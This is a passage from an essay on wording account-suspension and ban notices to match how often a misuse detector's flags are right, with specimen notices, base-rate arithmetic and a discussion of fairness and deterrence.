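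| 50–95% | "This appears to break a rule" | Suspending the account for up to a week | A person reads the whole conversation within a day and considers the user's reply |
| Above 95% | "This breaks a rule" | Closing the account, but keeping its data during any appeal | Two people agree before the closure, and a third hears the appeal |

When the probability of misconduct is below 9%, it is best to send no notice. More than ten in eleven recipients would be innocent, and even a short pause would do more harm than good, given the harms assumed here.

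If a phishing detector's flags are right 30% of the time, the company could write to the teacher:

> Our system flagged the bank email you pasted this morning as possible phishing. Most emails it flags turn out to be harmless. We've paused this chat until one of our staff has read it, which will be by 9 a.m. tomorrow. Your other chats still work. You can reply here if you'd like to tell us why you pasted the email.

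Every sentence is true whether or not she committed fraud. Telling her that most flags are wrong also makes it harder for her to read "possible" as a polite way of saying "probably".

Suppose that another detector looks for accounts that write bank emails and adapt them for many recipients, and that 80% of its flags are right. The company could write:

> The emails written in this account on 3 May appear to be phishing, which section 4 of our usage policy prohibits. About 8 in 10 flags like this one are right, so we may be wrong about yours. We've suspended the account as a precaution while a staff member reads the conversation. Please tell us what the emails were for. If we haven't reached a decision by 10 May, the account will reopen automatically.

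A company that trains bank staff to spot scams might get this notice and could answer it in a sentence. The number in the notice describes the detector's flags. "There is an 80% chance that you are a fraudster" may follow from the same data, but it judges the user's character. The automatic reopening prevents a suspension from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed the case.

After review, the company might be able to say more:

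> On 3 May somebody used this account to write 40 fake bank emails asking for card details. Two of our staff have read the conversation and concluded that the emails break section 4 of our usage policy. We've closed the account. If somebody else was using it, or if we've misunderstood, you can appeal until 3 November. A person who took no part in this decision will read your appeal, and we'll keep your data until the appeal is over.

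This notice is firm about the emails but doesn't use "you", which would require evidence of who was using the account in addition to high precision. "You meant to" would also require evidence of purpose, such as a message in which the user explains the plan.

Review can move a case into a higher band only if the company also checks how often its reviewers are right, because reviewers can repeat the detector's error.

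For some categories, missing a real case does so much more harm than acting on a wrong flag that the limits on action have to change. A company that suspects a planned attack may need to suspend an account at once or call the police even if only 20% of such flags are right. The limits on wording stay the same. If the company can tell the user anything, it should say only that its system flagged the conversation, and it should tell the police that four out of five such flags are wrong.

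Under this scale, a company also shouldn't write "may have" in a notice of a permanent ban, as Google did in its notice to Noah Dunnagan. If a wrongful closure is 20 times as bad as a missed violation, a company that permanently closes an account is acting as if it were at least 95% sure, and "may have" suggests far less. The company should either find better evidence or choose a milder action. Changing "may have" to "did" would make the wording match the ban, but it would be less honest because the evidence would be no stronger.

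Some doubt always remains, even above 95%. The closure notice therefore states what would change the decision, which helps an innocent person more than a vague adverb would.

### How to measure precision

Precision has to be estimated from cases that reviewers have checked, because the detector's own score may be badly calibrated. When a language model reports 90% confidence, that figure is based on one conversation and doesn't account for how many innocent users have similar ones. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell that the AI's confidence was random, and the recipient of a notice couldn't either.

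Intuition is a poor substitute for calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a hypothetical murder case in which the suspect starts with a 1% chance of guilt. The suspect's blood type matches a stain, as would the blood type of 6.3% of innocent people. A witness also reports seeing the suspect near the scene, which has a 70% chance of happening if the suspect is guilty and a 40% chance if not. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the chance of guilt to only 22%. A reviewer with two suspicious signals about an account could easily feel much surer of misconduct.

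A company also needs separate figures for each category of violation. Suppose it flags 98,000 accounts for spam, 97% of them correctly, and 2,000 for child exploitation, 40% of them correctly. Its overall precision is 96% because most of the flags are easy spam cases, and the scale would allow it to close accounts at that level. But 1,200 of the 2,000 people accused of child exploitation, the category where mistakes do the most damage, would be innocent.

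Averages over users can also hide mistakes. If 1 in 10 new accounts and 1 in 100 old ones break a rule, and a detector catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users in both groups, then about 92% of the new accounts it flags will be violators, but only 50% of the old ones. This share, called precision, may be lower still for security researchers, novelists and people writing in a second language. Precision also varies with the detector's score. Flags just above the threshold are usually the least reliable, so it makes sense to measure their precision separately.

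Using group figures raises Buchak's objection again. A company that sends harsher notices to people from one country because more of them have broken a rule is treating them as she says we shouldn't treat Jake. For traits such as nationality or first language, the company could measure every group and use the lowest figure for everyone. Some violators would get milder notices as a result, but no user would face a stronger accusation because of other people's behaviour. Separate treatment is easier to defend when it depends on something the user has done, such as getting approval for security research.

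Small samples limit what a company can claim. If reviewers check 60 flags in a category and find no mistakes, the true precision could still be as low as about 95%. A company may need months to collect enough cases in a rare category to justify the top band, and until then it should use the wording of a lower one.

### Deterrence and abuse

One objection to the scale is that hedged notices may deter fewer violators. The experiments on Wikipedia and Twitter found no sign that a polite warning works less well, but a warning can be polite without expressing doubt. A fraudster who reads that most flagged activity is harmless may well feel encouraged.

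The harm from hedging depends on the precision of the flags. Suppose that hedging leads an extra 10% of violators to offend again. Among 1,000 people flagged at a precision of 20%, there would be 20 more repeat offenders, while 800 innocent people would avoid an unfounded accusation. At 96%, there would be 96 more repeat offenders, and only 40 innocent people would avoid an accusation. The objection is therefore strongest where the scale already allows firm wording. In the lower bands, a company can recover some of the deterrent effect without accusing anyone by stating what will happen if a reviewer confirms the flag.

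Stated confidence could also help people evade the detector. If every notice gave the score for a particular message, a fraudster could keep rewording it until the score fell below the threshold. The specimen notices give only the precision for a whole category, which stays the same however somebody rewrites a message. The precision does tell a fraudster roughly what share of the people who get that notice are innocent, and some will use that in an appeal. But guilty people already claim to be innocent when they appeal, and a reviewer can check that claim against the conversation.

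For the most dangerous categories, even that figure may reveal too much about how well the company can detect them. The company could then leave out the number and keep the rest of the notice, including the wording that limits its claim, because "our system flagged this" gives an attacker no more information than "you broke our rules".
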